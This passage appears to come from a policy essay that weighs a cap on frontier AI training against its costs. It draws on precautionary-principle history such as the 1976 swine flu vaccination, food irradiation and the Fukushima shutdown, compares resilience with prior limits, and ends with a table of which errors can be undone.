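Jones and Bostrom both compare advanced AI with roughly the world as it is, but a cap on frontier training would still leave people with a good deal of AI. People could keep using existing models, developers could improve them in ways the cap allowed, and companies that have barely begun to use AI could go on adopting it. Jones mentions protein folding, drug discovery and image reading as existing uses, and specialised systems for such work usually need far less training compute than a frontier model. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause would even shift computing power from research to serving customers.

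The benefits of AI below the cap are available with or without the cap, so less is lost when the cap stops a harmless system. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, suppose AI below the cap raised growth from 2% to 4% a year, while AI above it would raise growth to 10%. The highest risk worth accepting to go above the cap would fall from 4.9% to 2.4%. If AI above the cap would also halve death rates, and the permitted AI achieved half of that reduction, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 29% to about 16%.

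Medical progress below the cap would also lower the risk of dying while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years with less risk of death than 10 years of waiting would carry today. He thinks this scenario is more likely if general AI is still several decades away.

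A cap's effect on harmless systems depends on where it is set. A cap well above the compute used for today's models would allow more models like them, so users would lose little at first, but it would also prevent little harm from models of that kind. Users would lose much more under a cap of 10^24 operations, because some existing models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues' treaty would go further by restricting research into efficient training, which could slow work on smaller systems too.

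Any effective cap would give up whatever only more capable general systems can do. Bostrom's rejuvenation therapies might be in this category, but nobody can show yet whether they are. Advocates who say that the cap sacrifices little because smaller models are good enough are making a forecast, as are critics who attribute every future cure to frontier models.

### The record of false alarms

Both sides also appeal to history. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (European Environment Agency, 2013), Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation. They accepted only four as false positives: mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. They conclude that the fear of false positives is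 misplaced.

Hansen and Tickner's result depends heavily on how they defined a false positive. A case counted only if the government had regulated and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the suspected risk wasn't real. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real risks. Hansen and Tickner did not count another third because the science was unsettled. They also excluded cases in which the government never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the problem was a new danger created by a precaution.

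An unsettled case may still be an unproven false positive. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier publication of the same study for labelling many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Cox argues that such criteria could explain why the study found so few false positives.

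The figure of four in 88 also doesn't measure how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because the cases are not a random sample of those rules. Most came from a few books and reports by people looking for overreaction. If these critics chose badly, the list would contain few false positives even if many existed elsewhere. Nobody counted how many precautions governments had taken in total.

The four accepted cases provide little evidence about caps because only one, food irradiation, involved holding back a technology. US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals that had eaten irradiated food, and began to allow more uses in the 1980s. Hansen and Tickner argue that the mistake had little effect on consumers because producers could make food safer in other ways, such as better hygiene. If the most capable AI systems could do things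 that nothing else could, there would be no such easy substitute for them during a halt.

The swine flu case shows that acting on a false positive need not be a bad decision. A soldier had died of a virus similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and every new flu strain scientists had seen had been followed by a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so if vaccination could prevent a loss of that size, the programme was worth its budget as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5%.

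The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to increase the risk of a rare neurological disease. Including legal claims and state spending, the program eventually cost about $225 million, which would put the break-even probability at about 6%. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Others feared it would take too long to distribute once people were falling ill. Regulators face the same tradeoff when they consider preparing an AI limit without imposing it.

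### Deaths after the Fukushima shutdown

Critics of precaution have better evidence from Japan. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, all of the country's nuclear power stations stopped operating. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that, as a result, utilities replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate that these extra deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

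In a later brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They say that deaths from higher prices probably exceeded this total within four years, if their estimates for the places they studied apply to the entire country.

The comparison is also odd because closing the other plants could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The shutdown could only reduce the chance of another one. If the shutdown killed at least as many people as the first accident, and a second accident would have killed the same number as the first, the shutdown saved lives only if a second accident was practically certain without it. If the worst plausible accident would have killed 10 times as many, the shutdown needed to reduce the chance of one by at least 10 percentage points. On deaths alone, a better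 comparison probably makes the shutdown look worse.

The evacuation was itself a precaution, so if some of those 1,232 people would have survived by staying at home, their deaths count as harm from precaution, and the accident looks less deadly by comparison. But deaths are only part of the harm from an accident that forces people from their homes. The government could perhaps also have prevented some of the cold-weather deaths by subsidising heating while keeping the plants closed.

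Japanese households already relied on the electricity they lost, whereas a cap on training larger models would take nothing away from current users. The closer parallel would be an order to switch off AI systems that hospitals or power grids depended on. The study still shows that the victims of a precaution can be hard to see. Investigators can count deaths in an evacuation, but finding people who died because heating cost more took statistical work. Identifying patients who died because nobody trained the model that would have helped to cure them would be harder still.

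Hansen and Tickner argue that orders for American nuclear plants had already fallen sharply before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because of high capital costs, inflation and weaker demand for electricity. They are replying to critics who blame fear of accidents for the halt in new plants that followed. A critic of an AI cap likewise has to show which projects would have gone ahead without it.

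History offers examples of both errors but not a rate that a regulator could apply to AI, because nothing happens whether a limit prevents a disaster or stops something harmless. People may therefore call a limit that worked a false alarm, or credit an unnecessary one with preventing a disaster.

### Resilience instead of prior limits

Some writers see deep uncertainty as a reason to oppose a cap. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that regulators can't use risk management to prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell considers some harm inevitable while people learn to use generative AI, and recommends rules for particular uses, ways to compensate victims, and possibly insurance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, also prefer resilience to restrictions based on fears of superintelligence. By resilience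 they mean improving society's ability to cope with whatever happens, for instance through stronger cyber defences.

This approach has advantages for frequent, survivable harms. If a hiring system discriminates or a medical chatbot gives bad advice, regulators can find out, compensate the victims and correct the rule. Small models can cause such harms too, so a cap on frontier training would do little to prevent them. Stronger defences also help against attackers beyond the reach of domestic limits, and they cost relatively little if the feared attack never comes.

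Liability is much weaker against a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. An insurer can't compensate the victims of human extinction, and a developer worth $10 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo object that liability regimes rely too much on verification and tort law after the harm has happened. Gradual release can also produce the weak optimism described earlier.

Uncertainty alone can't settle this argument, because the answer depends on how dangerous systems fail, and people disagree about that for AI. Howell's conclusion follows if the first serious failure is likely to be small enough to learn from, while the case for a prior limit follows if that failure could be final.

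Winter and Bullock take a middle position, in which governments acquire information, expertise and flexible legal powers now but hold off on strict regulation until it is clearly needed. They assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, but argue that pessimists should support the plan too. They criticise the precautionary principle for giving little guidance about what to regulate. Their plan limits the harm from restricting systems that turn out to be harmless, but it protects people only if there is a recognisable warning and the government then acts in time. Someone who expects an abrupt catastrophe can fairly reply that governments may lose the chance to regulate before they use it.

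### Errors that people can undo

Advocates of a cap often say that people can lift a limit but can't bring back a lost civilisation. That is a good reason to treat stopping a harmless system differently from allowing a catastrophic one, though lifting a limit doesn't always reverse the losses it caused.

| Error | What people can put right | What they may not recover |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger applies to a harmless model | They can drop the extra duties | The time and money already spent |
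| A ban stops one harmless model | They can approve it later | A small developer that has closed |
| A cap stops a safe line of development | They can lift the cap and resume training | Lives lost during the delay, or a lead over a rival |
| A company releases a harmful product | It can withdraw the product and pay compensation | Injuries and deaths |
| A developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download | It can stop offering the download | Copies that other people have already made |
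| An AI system escapes human control | Possibly nothing | Possibly everything |

Financial losses are the easiest to reverse. Banks that had to hold more capital than they needed could return it to shareholders after the rules changed. A product that goes on sale a year late can also recover most of its value, though not for people who needed it in the meantime.

A lost lead is harder to recover. If a cap binds careful developers while careless foreign ones continue, lifting it later won't put the careful ones back in front. Bostrom lists other ways pauses can do lasting damage. Work may move into secret or military programmes with less oversight. A government may build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and keep that apparatus afterwards. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden and riskier jump when it ends.

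Institutions and public trust can also fail to recover. After US regulators allowed more irradiated food, consumers were still reluctant to buy it, and many observers see this as the main reason the technology never spread widely. But if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse to support another one when the danger is real.

The most damaging false positive is a temporary limit that becomes permanent. In the original table, a permanent cap gives up 80 units if scaling is safe and breaks even when the probability that scaling is dangerous is about 14%. If a two-year cap gives up only 20 units and people learn during that time whether scaling is dangerous, it breaks even at about 4%. If there is a 50% chance that the government never lifts the two-year cap, the expected loss when scaling is safe rises to 50 units and the break-even probability rises to about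 9%.

Anyone who defends a cap as reversible should therefore be able to say what people will learn while it is in force, who will decide to lift it, and what will keep the necessary researchers and institutions going until then. If the cap might let a careless rival take the lead, they must also count the harm that rival could do, because lifting the cap would not undo that harm.
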